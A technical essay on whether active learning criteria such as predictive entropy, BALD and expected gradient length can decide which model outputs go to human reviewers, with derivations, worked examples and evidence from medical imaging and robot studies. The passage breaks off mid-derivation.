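# Using active learning criteria to decide which model outputs people should review

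## Choosing training examples and calling in a reviewer

Active learning is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm chooses which unlabelled examples people should label next. It is useful because data are often much easier to collect than to label. In *Active Learning Literature Survey*, Settles (2009) gives the example of speech, where one minute of recording can take ten minutes to annotate word by word and nearly seven hours to annotate sound by sound. To make good use of a labelling budget, the algorithm ranks the unlabelled examples by a score called the acquisition criterion. Most of the common criteria measure either how unsure the model is about an example or how much its label would change the model.

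Such scores also look useful after training. A model in use can produce far more answers than people can check, and the answers most worth checking are those to inputs the model can't handle well. Deferral means passing an input or output to a person, the reviewer, instead of letting the model's answer stand. An operator who already has a score for how much a label would teach the model might hope to use the same score to decide when to defer. Whether that works depends on how similar choosing training examples is to choosing what to send to a reviewer.

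The wider problem is scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems when human attention is scarce or the work is hard for people to judge. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, framed it as a problem of limited time for oversight. Its running example is an office-cleaning robot whose user cannot spend hours inspecting the result of every training run. The paper calls active learning, where the robot asks for feedback on the runs it would learn most from, the most interesting setting. It covers deferral separately, under safe exploration, where an agent could check potentially unsafe actions with a human if it can judge well which actions are risky.

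Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define the problem by difficulty instead, as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. In their experiment, people who could question an unreliable AI assistant beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points on hard reading and exam questions, and beat their own unaided scores by up to 36 points. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, lists both problems, the cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of what people have to evaluate. A score that picks cases for review can help with the cost, but it does little for a reviewer who cannot tell whether an answer is right. As of October 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI lab using scalable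 oversight protocols in production.

### Two ways to spend a person's time

Active learning usually selects examples from a large pool of unlabelled inputs. The algorithm trains a model on a small labelled set, scores every input in the pool, sends the top-scoring ones to annotators, adds the new labels to the training set and trains again. It repeats these steps until the budget runs out. Settles illustrates the gain with a toy problem of 400 points from two clusters. A simple classifier reached 70% accuracy when it learned from 30 random points and 90% when it learned from the 30 points it was least sure about. The gap was smaller on a real task, telling newsgroup posts about baseball from posts about hockey, where active learning reached 81% after 30 labels and random selection reached 73%.

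In favourable cases, choosing which points to label means far fewer labels are needed. Hino (2020), in *Active Learning*, gives the example of a line on which every point left of an unknown threshold belongs to one class and every point right of it to the other. Locating the threshold within an error of ε by random labelling takes a number of labels proportional to 1/ε. Always labelling the midpoint of the remaining gap takes only about log(1/ε), or roughly ten labels where random sampling needs about a thousand. Hino notes that this is an ideal case without noise, and that such speed-ups are not always possible.

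In deferral, a model is already answering inputs as they arrive, and for each one the system either accepts the model's answer or sends the case to a reviewer. An early formulation by Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, learns both a classifier that predicts the answer and a rejector that decides whether the classifier or the expert should predict. Consulting the expert usually has a price. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) describes a version of the problem in which each expert charges a fee, and a consultation is worth it when the expected reduction in error exceeds the fee.

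Active learning and deferral both score an input and then decide whether to send it to a person. They differ in when the benefit arrives. Nobody is waiting for the answer to an input in a training pool, so a label there is useful only for its effect on the retrained model, which applies to every input that model later receives. Deferral helps immediately, but only with the input being reviewed.

An input that resembles nothing else in the data makes a poor training query, because its label is unlikely to improve accuracy on the data as a whole. Settles notes that uncertainty scores and expected-change scores may pick such inputs anyway, and treats this as a fault. It could be useful in a reviewer's queue, though, since the model may be wrong on those very inputs. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) makes the point formally. The value of a label is the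 change in error over the whole distribution of inputs, while the model's avoidable error on one input concerns that input alone. An input on which the model is badly wrong can therefore be nearly useless as a training example if similar inputs hardly ever occur.

Near-duplicates cause the opposite problem. Hino warns that taking the top k inputs from a pool may produce k similar ones, which wastes labels because the model would learn most of what they can teach from the first. In deployment, each of those k inputs belongs to someone who wants an answer, and a reviewer who corrects one answer leaves the others uncorrected.

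A pool also lets the algorithm compare every candidate before requesting any labels, so only the order of the scores matters. A deferral system has to decide on each input as it arrives, without knowing what will follow, so it also needs a threshold. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, analyse a language model whose doubtful answers go into a queue for human experts. They show that the best threshold depends on the time remaining and the current backlog, because every deferral may lengthen the wait for later ones. Some active learning is stream-based and also decides item by item, but it discards the inputs it passes over, whereas a deferral system still answers them, possibly wrongly.

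An annotator also supplies something different from a reviewer: a label for retraining the model, which then makes the decisions, whereas the reviewer makes the decision directly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, includes people who take over when a system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, and experts who evaluate single outputs and edge cases. The reviewer's skill on the particular input therefore matters a great deal, which is why Mozannar and Sontag want the model to adapt to the expert it works with. The usual acquisition criteria contain no term for who will answer.

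Choosing training examples and calling in a reviewer overlap when the reviewer's answers go back into the system. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Proutiere and colleagues, 2025) studies a question-answering system that starts with no examples. For each query, the system either guesses and gets no feedback, or pays an expert, whose answer resolves the query and is added to the system's examples. One of the paper's algorithms tracks, for each label, the smallest convex region containing all the queries the expert gave that label. It answers alone when a new query falls inside one of these regions and calls the expert otherwise. If the true classes occupy convex regions and the expert is always right, the algorithm makes no errors.

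Saketos and colleagues warn that a system in this arrangement can overestimate the accuracy of its answers, stop deferring them to reviewers, and so lose the feedback that would have corrected the overestimate. They address this by using a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy until enough reviews have come in.

*Active Learning via Perfect Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2012) proves that stream-based active learning can be reduced to an extreme form of deferral, in which the classifier abstains unless its answer is certain to be right. The reduction preserves fast learning. The result covers the "realizable" case, where some classifier available to the learner makes no errors. Outside that case, inputs can be ambiguous, and an ambiguous input can be useless as a training example but still risky for the model to answer.

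### Kinds of uncertainty, and how to keep score

Aleatoric uncertainty is uncertainty that more training data would not remove, because the input itself is ambiguous or noisy. A handwritten digit halfway between a 1 and a 7 stays ambiguous however many digits a model has seen. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two by defining aleatoric uncertainty as what would remain even if the learner knew the true probability of every outcome.

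*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that defining epistemic uncertainty as the kind more data would reduce is incomplete until one says which data. For example, a model trained only on daylight photographs might learn nothing about night scenes from another million daylight photographs, even though its trouble with night scenes is ignorance in any ordinary sense.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source than the training data. It may still belong to a class the model knows, such as a cartoon of a cat given to a model trained on photographs of cats, or it may belong to a class that wasn't in the training data. Whether an input is OOD depends on where it came from, and the model's uncertainty may not reflect that. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) imagine a classifier that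 can only tell cats from dogs and is given a picture of an airplane. If the airplane has the features that separate cats from dogs, the classifier may label it a cat or a dog with high confidence.

To compare deferral scores one also needs some measures of success, and Paplhám and colleagues define the main ones:

- Coverage is the share of inputs on which the system accepts the model's own answer.
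- Risk is the model's expected loss on an input, whatever its cause. Averaged over the accepted inputs, it describes how well the system does on the cases it keeps.
- Regret is the part of the risk that the best possible predictor would avoid. What is left over is the aleatoric part.
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a score ranks a random bad case above a random good one. A score no better than chance gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

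Regret is the hard one to estimate, because it depends on the true probabilities of the labels and most datasets record only one label per input. Paplhám and colleagues estimate it on datasets with multiple labels per input, including CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty human labels for each of 10,000 small photographs.

### Entropy and BALD

Predictive entropy measures how spread out the model's predicted probabilities are. For an input $x$ with possible labels $y$ it is

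$$H(p) = -\sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\,\log p(y \mid x).$$

Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability, and largest when all labels are equally likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the maximum for two classes is log 2, about 0.693. Computing entropy requires only one model.

BALD, or Bayesian active learning by disagreement, needs several models, or several plausible settings of one model's parameters. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, began with the goal of requesting the label that would, on average, most reduce uncertainty about the parameters. Calculating this directly means updating the model for every candidate input and every label the input might turn out to have. The quantity is, however, the mutual information between the label and the parameters, and mutual information is symmetric: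 what the label would reveal about the parameters equals what the parameters would reveal about the label. So the whole calculation can run on predicted probabilities, with no retraining for each candidate. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) gives the form for an ensemble, meaning a set of $M$ separately trained models. With member predictions $p_1, \dots, p_M$ and average prediction $\bar{p}$,

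$$\mathrm{BALD}(x) \approx H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m).$$

This is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members' individual predictions. The first term measures the total uncertainty. The second estimates the aleatoric part, and the difference estimates the epistemic part. The value is high when the members' predictions are individually confident but differ from one another.

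Expected model change is a family of criteria that score an input by how much learning its label would alter the model.

### Four inputs

A small example shows what the two formulas can and cannot detect. Take two classes and an ensemble of two members, and count a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. To fill in risk and regret one has to stipulate the truth:

- Input A really is a coin flip.
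- On input B the first member is right about the probabilities.
- On input C both members are right about them.
- Input D is unfamiliar, and both members favour the first class when the answer is certainly the second.

| Input | Member 1 | Member 2 | Entropy (nats) | BALD (nats) | Risk | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.05 / 0.95 | 0.693 | 0.495 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
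| C | 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.199 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| D | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.056 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

For B, the two predictions average to 0.5 / 0.5, so the total entropy is 0.693. Each member's prediction has an entropy of 0.199. The difference, computed from the unrounded values, is 0.495. The ensemble can only guess on B, so it errs half the time. The best possible predictor would err 5% of the time, so the regret is 0.45.

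Entropy gives A and B the same score, while BALD scores B higher. BALD's ranking is clearly right for choosing training examples, because a label for B is evidence about which member to believe, while a label for A is as random as a coin toss. The ranking is less clearly right for deferral, because the ensemble is as likely to be wrong on A as on B. Whether A belongs in the review queue depends on the reviewer. A radiologist who sees only the same blurred scan will do no better than the model, but one who can order a second scan might.

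D is the worst case in the table, and neither score flags it. With a budget of one review, choosing by BALD sends B to the reviewer, and the average risk on the three accepted answers is 0.52, hardly different from 0.51 with no review. Sending D instead would have lowered it to 0.35. For detecting D among the four answers, entropy has an AUROC of 0 because it ranks D below the other three. BALD has an AUROC of one third, if ties count as half. Both scores are computed only from the members' probabilities, which don't reveal a confident mistake that all the members share.

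The example is designed to make both scores fail, and how much D matters depends on how often such inputs occur. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) gives reason to think they are not rare. It examines ensembles of networks that learn from data made of nodes and links. The members started from different random weights but learned nearly the same function. They still agreed when the inputs shifted away from the training data and errors grew, when disagreement would have helped identify the errors.

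Language models have a similar problem, even across separately built systems. When two models both get a multiple-choice question with three wrong options wrong, they would pick the same wrong option a third of the time if they chose at random. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds substantial agreement on wrong answers, including 97% agreement between two closely related Llama models from Meta. More accurate models also tended to have more strongly correlated errors, so the problem may persist as models improve.

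### Four views

There are four views about which score should decide what a reviewer sees.

To choose training examples, the operator should use BALD, because disagreement between plausible models shows where the model lacks knowledge. An example should not go to the reviewer only because it is ambiguous.

Supporters of expected model change would rank outputs by how much a label would change the model's parameters. They reason that a large change suggests that training did not prepare the model for that input.

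The case for using plain predictive uncertainty is that a reviewer should see the answers most likely to be wrong, whatever the reason, and that entropy or a similar score from a single model identifies them with little computation.

The remaining view is that deferral needs its own criterion, which estimates how much this reviewer would improve the outcome on this input and weighs that against the cost of asking.

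## The case for BALD, which looks for disagreement between plausible models

A label can teach a model something only where the training data left a question open. Supporters of BALD hold that these are also the inputs where the model's errors are avoidable, which are the only ones where review can help. BALD is zero on a purely ambiguous input, where neither a label nor a second opinion would settle much. When models that fit the training data equally well predict different labels, at least one must be wrong, and someone who knows the answer can say which.

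Houlsby and colleagues criticized maximum entropy sampling, an older method for choosing training data that ranks inputs by predictive entropy alone. In classification, it can keep requesting labels for inputs near the boundary between classes, or for inputs whose labels are mostly noise. A review queue ranked by entropy could likewise fill up with cases where the reviewer, like the model, can only guess.

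### BALD as expected regret

The two uses are also linked mathematically through log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability a prediction gave to the true label. Each setting $\theta$ of the model's parameters gives label probabilities $p_\theta(y \mid x)$. The posterior is the probability distribution over these settings given the training data. A Bayesian model predicts $q(y \mid x)$, the average of $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the posterior.

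Suppose for a moment that one particular $\theta$ is the truth. The best possible predictor would then report $p_\theta$, with an expected loss equal to its entropy $H(p_\theta)$. The model reports $q$ instead, and its regret is the difference between the two expected losses:

$$-\sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\log q(y \mid x) - H(p_\theta) = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\log\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}.$$

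The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Since nobody knows which $\theta$ is true, the model can only average the regret over the posterior. The average of $p_\theta$ is $q$, so the first term on the left becomes the entropy of $q$:

$$\mathbb{E}_\theta[\text{regret}] = H(q) - \mathbb{E}_\theta[H(p_\theta)] = \mathrm{BALD}(x).$$

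*From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) gives BALD in the divergence form, and Paplhám and colleagues state that it equals expected regret. So the information a label should provide about the parameters equals the avoidable loss the model should currently expect on that input. For input B in the earlier four-input example, whichever of the ensemble's two members is right, the expected loss of the ensemble's even split is 0.495 nats higher than that of the member's own prediction, which matches B's BALD score.

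The equality holds only for log loss. Suppose two members assign probabilities of 0.95 and 0.55 to the first class. BALD is then about 0.12 nats, but the expected regret is zero if only the chosen label counts, because both members and their average choose the same label. An operator who uses the probabilities themselves, say to set a drug dose or an insurance premium, has more reason to care about this disagreement than one who uses only the label.

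The posterior also has to be right. BALD is the expected regret under the model's posterior, which Paplhám and colleagues distinguish from the actual regret. On input D, where both members made the same confident but wrong prediction, BALD is zero, but the actual regret under log loss is about 4.6 nats.

### Approximating the posterior

No one can compute the exact posterior of a large neural network, so in practice BALD is only as good as the approximation behind it. There are three common ones:

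- **Dropout at test time.** Dropout switches off random units of a network during training. If the operator leaves it on afterwards, each pass over the same input gives a slightly different prediction, and the passes serve as samples from an approximate posterior.
- **Deep ensembles.** Each member of an ensemble, trained from its own random starting point, counts as one plausible model.
- **The Laplace approximation.** This places a bell-shaped distribution around the trained parameters, wide in the directions where the training data constrain them little. *BALD-SAM* (2026) applies it only to the last layer of an image-segmentation model and uses BALD to choose where on an image to ask for the next label.

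The choice of approximation can matter as much as the choice of score. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, replaced between 10% and 50% of the training labels at random, which should raise the aleatoric estimate and leave BALD roughly unchanged. When they trained a whole image classifier as a Bayesian network, BALD moved by at most 0.04% for each 1% change in the aleatoric estimate. When they froze a pretrained network and made only its final part Bayesian, BALD moved by between 0.7% and 1.8%, so it no longer separated ignorance from noise. This is a problem for large pretrained models, because a Bayesian last layer is the way to get a posterior for them without much compute. Toure and Stephens did not test the Laplace approximation, though, so *BALD-SAM*'s version may behave differently.

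### Deferral to doctors

Most tests of deferral by model disagreement come from medical imaging. In *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection* (2017), Leibig, Allken and colleagues trained networks to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from photographs of the retina. They ran each of 53,576 test photographs through the network repeatedly with dropout on, and deferred the ones whose predictions varied most. Deferring 20% raised accuracy on the rest from about 87% to at least 90%. The deferred photographs also included more patients with one healthy and one diseased eye, whom a doctor would want to examine anyway.

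This study used the standard deviation of the predictions as its score, which is closely related to BALD. The entropy of the averaged prediction worked about as well. The entropy of a single pass with dropout off did worse, and for mild disease it was worse than deferring at random until the deferral rate reached about 30%. So the study supports averaging over plausible models, but it gives no particular reason to subtract the aleatoric part, as BALD does.

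Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, chose total uncertainty because ambiguity and ignorance can both cause a wrong diagnosis. In one test of how the networks handle a change in patients, they trained them on eyes with at most moderate disease and then had them diagnose severe cases. Accuracy rose steadily as the networks deferred more cases. The dropout network made no errors on the remaining cases once it had deferred about half, while an ordinary network had to defer nearly 20 percentage points more to achieve this.

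The other test applied networks trained on American photographs to photographs from an Indian clinic, with different patients and cameras, and most methods failed. A deep ensemble's AUROC for telling diseased eyes from healthy ones fell from 94.2% to 91.2% with half of the cases deferred, and to 67.4% with 70% deferred. Its accuracy on the remaining cases did improve, from 87.5% to 92.4% with half deferred, so the AUROC alone makes the result look worse than it was.

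Toure and Stephens ran a direct comparison of BALD with entropy on about 40,000 retinal photographs from three public collections. Their measure was the share of serious cases kept by the model that it then called safe. With a fifth of all photographs deferred, the share was 40.1% for entropy and 33.9% for BALD. This is the best medical evidence for BALD here, and the same experiment shows how to improve on it. Toure and Stephens split BALD into one contribution per disease grade,

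$$C_k(x) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[p_k]}{2\,\mathbb{E}[p_k]},$$

where the variance and mean of the grade's probability $p_k$ run over the posterior samples. The contributions add up to approximately BALD. Deferring by the larger of the contributions from the two serious grades lowered the share of missed cases to 30.2%. Over all deferral rates, its advantage over BALD was large with the original posterior and almost vanished when dropout supplied the samples.

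The results for thyroid scans are less favourable. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (Sadib, Mukit and colleagues, 2026) used BALD, calculated from five networks, as its main deferral score, and also deferred cases with middling probabilities of cancer. The system sent 31% of 5,000 images to radiologists and wrongly suggested no biopsy for 14 of 3,574 malignant nodules. Yet two simpler scores, the variance of the predictions and the probability of the top class, ranked the errors better than BALD. One would expect this if many of the errors came from ambiguous images.

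Sadib and colleagues then applied a stricter policy to 614 images from another source, using a BALD threshold that half of the development images would pass. The policy sent 83.7% of the new images to radiologists. Referring so many was justified because the ensemble's AUROC had dropped from 0.94 to 0.79, but a clinic with few radiologists could hardly use such a system.

Thresholds can also be fragile even when the hospital stays the same. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) compares uncertainty scores with models that learn when to defer. The learned models got worse once they deferred more than about 15% or 40% of images, depending on the model, while accuracy under most uncertainty scores kept rising. But the scores bunched near zero, and a small change in the threshold sometimes made the system defer everything.

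### Robots that ask for demonstrations and for help

Few experiments use one score for both purposes. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) does so with simulated robots that follow written instructions to handle household objects. A policy here is the network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. The paper's disagreement score compares the movements that two separately trained policies would generate. It rests on the same idea as BALD, though it isn't mutual information.

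For training, the robot requested five demonstrations in each of 15 rounds. Its final success rate was 61.9% when it chose them by disagreement and 54.7% when it chose them at random. For deferral, the robot handed the starting situations with the highest scores to a stronger policy, a stand-in for a person. On a scale where 0 is deferral at random and 1 is the best possible order in hindsight, ranking by disagreement achieved 0.48, while ranking by three scores based on the entropy of a single policy's outputs achieved between −0.13 and 0.29.

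This is good support for the one-score view, with a large qualification. Counting how many demonstrations of each task the robot was trained on scored 0.52. Disagreement had mostly identified the tasks missing from the training data, and within a task it did little better than chance, at 0.07. Keller and colleagues then varied the situations within each task, for example by rewording instructions or blacking out a camera, and disagreement reached 0.40. However, the stronger policy had trained on the same kinds of change, so it could handle many of the situations it received. When an object partly hid the target from the camera, the stronger policy did 9 percentage points worse than the robot it was meant to help.

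The paper's main proposal measures how far a situation lies from the training demonstrations in the policy's own internal representation, so it doesn't need a second policy. Two versions of this measure scored 0.50 and 0.51 for deferral, and one of them led to 65.7% success after training, with scoring up to about 50 times faster. If these results hold on real robots, an operator could use one epistemic score for both deferral and training without computing disagreement.

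### Odd inputs

The best-known criticism of BALD concerns its original use. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, point out that the formula does not account for which inputs the model will meet. They construct a case in which the model only has to predict on the interval from 0 to 1 but can request labels at any distance from it. As the requested points get further away, the information gained about the parameters grows without limit, while the information gained about predictions on the interval shrinks to zero. In their experiments, enlarging the pool made BALD's choices worse, because a larger pool contains more obscure inputs.

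They propose the expected predictive information gain (EPIG), which measures what a label at $x$ would reveal about the label $y_*$ of a random input $x_*$ from the distribution of interest $p_*$:

$$\mathrm{EPIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x_* \sim p_*}\big[I(y; y_* \mid x, x_*)\big].$$

Here $I$ is mutual information. EPIG often led to more accurate models than BALD, most clearly when the pool held many irrelevant inputs.

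This criticism is much weaker for deferral, because an obscure input in deployment still needs an answer. EPIG would give that input a low score because few others resemble it. BALD is therefore better suited to deferral than to training, which is strange for a criterion designed to choose training data. This also weakens the claim that one score is best for both.

The defence also assumes that BALD is high on odd inputs, which isn't guaranteed for neural networks. When Leibig and colleagues gave their retina networks 49,101 everyday photographs, the networks' uncertainty about them overlapped heavily with their uncertainty about ordinary retinal images. A separate network that learned to reconstruct the retina networks' internal features distinguished the two kinds of image much more clearly.

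### Axioms and shared blind spots

Some theorists doubt that mutual information properly measures ignorance. In 2023 Wimmer and colleagues listed axioms that a measure of epistemic uncertainty should satisfy, and mutual information violates some of them. Under one axiom, uncertainty should be greatest when every possible set of label probabilities is equally plausible. With two classes, that state of complete ignorance has a BALD score of 0.19 nats, whereas two models that are certain of opposite labels score 0.69. Under another, shifting all the predictions by the same amount should not change the uncertainty. But two models that assign probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 to a class have a BALD score of 0.02, and lowering both probabilities by 0.35, to 0.05 and 0.25, raises the score to 0.04.

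One reply is that BALD can be read as expected regret under log loss, where a given error in a probability adds more loss when the probability is small. A score for expected regret should therefore rise there. Toure and Stephens argue that this sensitivity is useful when the rare classes are the dangerous ones. On the retinal photographs, a variance score that satisfies the second axiom missed more of the serious cases than their own score, which violates it. The axioms do show that BALD is a poor general measure of ignorance, but it can still suit an operator who wants to estimate expected log-loss regret.

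Shared blind spots, like the one on input D, are a more serious problem. Paplhám and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers retrained models on many datasets from a known synthetic process. Methods that estimate uncertainty from a spread of plausible predictions captured only part of the variation between the retrained models and none of their common bias. Supporters of BALD can fairly blame the approximation, since a correct posterior would give some weight to models without the bias. But an operator never has the correct posterior, and can't tell from a BALD score of zero whether the members agree because they are right or because they all learned the same mistake.

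## The case for expected model change

Unlike BALD, expected model change needs only the model in use. Training has already fitted the model's parameters to inputs like those in the training data, so a label for another similar input should change the parameters little. If a label would cause a large update, the model probably has not learned that input.

The criterion began as a way to choose training data. *Multiple-Instance Active Learning* (Settles, Craven and Ray, 2007) dealt with labels that apply to a whole group of examples, called a bag. Every example in a negative bag is negative, while a positive bag contains at least one positive example that the label doesn't identify. The learner could request labels for single examples from positive bags, so it needed a score for choosing among them. *Towards Efficient Active Learning in NLP via Pretrained Representations* (Vysogorets and Gopal,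 2024) credits the 2007 paper with the first use of the expected gradient norm to make this choice.

### From a label to an update

Most neural networks learn by gradient descent, which lowers a loss in small steps. For a classifier the loss on input $x$ with label $y$ is usually the log loss, $\ell(x,y) = -\log p(y \mid x)$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \ell$ lists how fast the loss changes with each parameter, and one step moves the parameters from $\theta$ to

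$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \ell(x, y).$$

The learning rate $\eta$ is the same for every input, so ranking inputs by the length of their gradients also ranks them by the size of the update. Retraining would also include the old examples, but training normally stops where their average gradient is close to zero, so nearly all of the update comes from the new example.

Nobody knows the label in advance, so the usual form of the criterion, expected gradient length (EGL), averages over all the possible labels. The weights are the model's own probabilities:

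$$\mathrm{EGL}(x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\lVert \nabla_\theta \ell(x, y) \rVert.$$

The double bars stand for the length, or norm, of the gradient. The original criterion used the norm itself, while many later papers, including Vysogorets and Gopal's, use its square.

### The last layer, step by step

For the last layer of a classifier, EGL has a simple closed form. Let $h$ be the vector of features that the network feeds into this layer, and $W$ the layer's weights. The layer computes a number $z_k = \sum_i W_{ik} h_i$ for each class $k$, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

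$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The log loss for label $y$ is then $-z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Its derivative with respect to $z_k$ is $p_k - 1$ when $k$ is the label and $p_k$ when it isn't. Because $W_{ik}$ affects the loss only through $z_k$, and multiplies $h_i$ there, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_{ik}} = h_i\,(p_k - \mathbf{1}[k = y]),$$

where the bold 1 equals one for the label and zero otherwise.

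The L1 norm of the gradient is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Each entry is a feature times a term for the class, so the sum splits into a product. The label contributes $1 - p_y$ to the class part. The other classes contribute their probabilities, which also add up to $1 - p_y$. So

$$\lVert \nabla_W \ell(x,y) \rVert_1 = 2\,\lVert h \rVert_1\,(1 - p_y).$$

Averaging over labels with weights $p_y$ gives

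$$\mathrm{EGL}(x) = 2\,\lVert h \rVert_1 \sum_k p_k (1 - p_k).$$

Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, give the same formula under the name ExGrad.

The sum in this formula is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the model's predicted distribution differ. It behaves much like entropy, because $-\log p$ is roughly $1 - p$ when $p$ is near one. The sum and the entropy always rank inputs in the same order when there are two classes, but they can disagree when there are three. For example, probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have a larger sum than probabilities of 0.68, 0.16 and 0.16 (0.50 against 0.49) but a smaller entropy (0.69 nats against 0.85).

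So if the operator uses only the last layer, almost everything EGL adds to predictive uncertainty comes from the feature norm $\lVert h \rVert_1$. This could be useful, since two inputs with identical probabilities may have very different features. But it helps only if inputs the model handles badly tend to have larger feature norms.

### The four inputs again

To score the four inputs from the earlier example, we use the average of the two members' predictions as the model's prediction. We assume the feature norm is 10 for A, B and C, and 4 for D, which is unfamiliar and activates the features only weakly. The table also gives the gradient length for each possible label.

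| Input | Prediction | Feature norm | Length if class 1 | Length if class 2 | EGL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 / 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 0.5 / 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 0.95 / 0.05 | 10 | 1 | 19 | 1.9 |
| D | 0.99 / 0.01 | 4 | 0.08 | 7.9 | 0.16 |

EGL gives the coin flip A and the disputed input B the same score, as entropy does. It puts D last, although D is the one input the model is certain to get wrong. D's weak features lower its score, but they aren't the main reason it ranks last. With a feature norm of 10, D would still score only 0.40, and it would need a norm of about 48 to match C's score.

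The gradient lengths for individual labels explain the failure. D belongs to the second class, and that label would produce a gradient of length 7.9, nearly as long as A's, so the intuition about unlearned inputs holds for D. But EGL weights each length by the model's predicted probability for that label. The model's prediction is wrong and gives the correct label a probability of only 0.01, so the long gradient adds just 0.08 to the average. The large update would appear only after a reviewer supplied the label, which is too late to help decide whether to ask for a review.

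### What EGL has to do with BALD

EGL looks like a rule of thumb beside BALD, which measures information about the parameters. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information*, connect the two through a Gaussian posterior like that of the Laplace approximation. Its precision matrix $\Lambda$, the inverse of the parameter covariance, is large in the directions that the training data pin down. A label for $x$ is expected to add the Fisher information

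$$F(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\nabla_\theta \ell(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \ell(x,y)^{\top}\big]$$

to the precision, where $y$ follows the model's predicted probabilities. The diagonal entries of $F(x)$ are the expected squares of the gradient's entries, so they add up to the squared form of EGL.

Under the approximation, the information gained from a label, which is BALD, satisfies

$$2\,\mathrm{BALD}(x) \lesssim \log\det\big(\Lambda + F(x)\big) - \log\det \Lambda.$$

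Kirsch and Gal then keep only the diagonal of the matrix $\Lambda + F(x)$, which can only raise its determinant, and replace each logarithm $\log a$ with the larger quantity $a - 1$. The result is

$$2\,\mathrm{BALD}(x) \lesssim \mathbb{E}_{y}\lVert \nabla_\theta \ell(x,y) \rVert^2 + \text{constant}.$$

The constant contains everything that depends on $\Lambda$, including the information about what the training data covered. The constant is the same for every input, so this information has no effect on the ranking.

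A model with two parameters shows how much this can matter. Suppose the training data fixed one parameter firmly, with a precision of 100, and the other loosely, with a precision of 1. Two inputs both have an expected squared gradient of 1, but one would change only the firm parameter and the other only the loose one. In the Gaussian approximation, a label gives 0.005 nats of information about the firm parameter and 0.35 nats about the loose one, about 70 times as much. EGL scores both inputs equally. The bound is 47.7 nats for each, although a label with two possible values can never carry more than 0.69 nats.

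So the result relates EGL to BALD, but it is weak support for using EGL in place of BALD, because a high upper bound doesn't imply a high value of the quantity it bounds. Kirsch and Gal also derive a version that keeps the covariance, half the trace of $F(x)\Lambda^{-1}$, which gives 0.005 and 0.5 for the two inputs. In their own comparison, this version ranked inputs much as BALD did, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

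The covariance could also separate A from B. For the last layer, the squared form of EGL with the Euclidean norm is $\lVert h \rVert_2^2 \sum_k p_k(1-p_k)$. If the covariance is the same matrix $S$ for every class, keeping it replaces $\lVert h \rVert_2^2$ with $h^{\top} S h$, which is large when the features point in a direction that was rare in training, even if they are weak. Two inputs with equal probabilities and equally long feature vectors can then get different scores. Omitting the covariance is a serious problem for deferral because a score for unlearned inputs should detect unfamiliar features.

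### Replacing the covariance with the identity

Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, published in March 2026, argue that large models can do without the covariance. They begin with the variance of a predicted probability across the posterior. A first-order approximation turns it into

$$\mathrm{Var}_\theta[p(y \mid x)] \approx g^{\top}\,\mathrm{Cov}[\theta]\,g, \qquad g = \nabla_\theta\, p(y \mid x).$$

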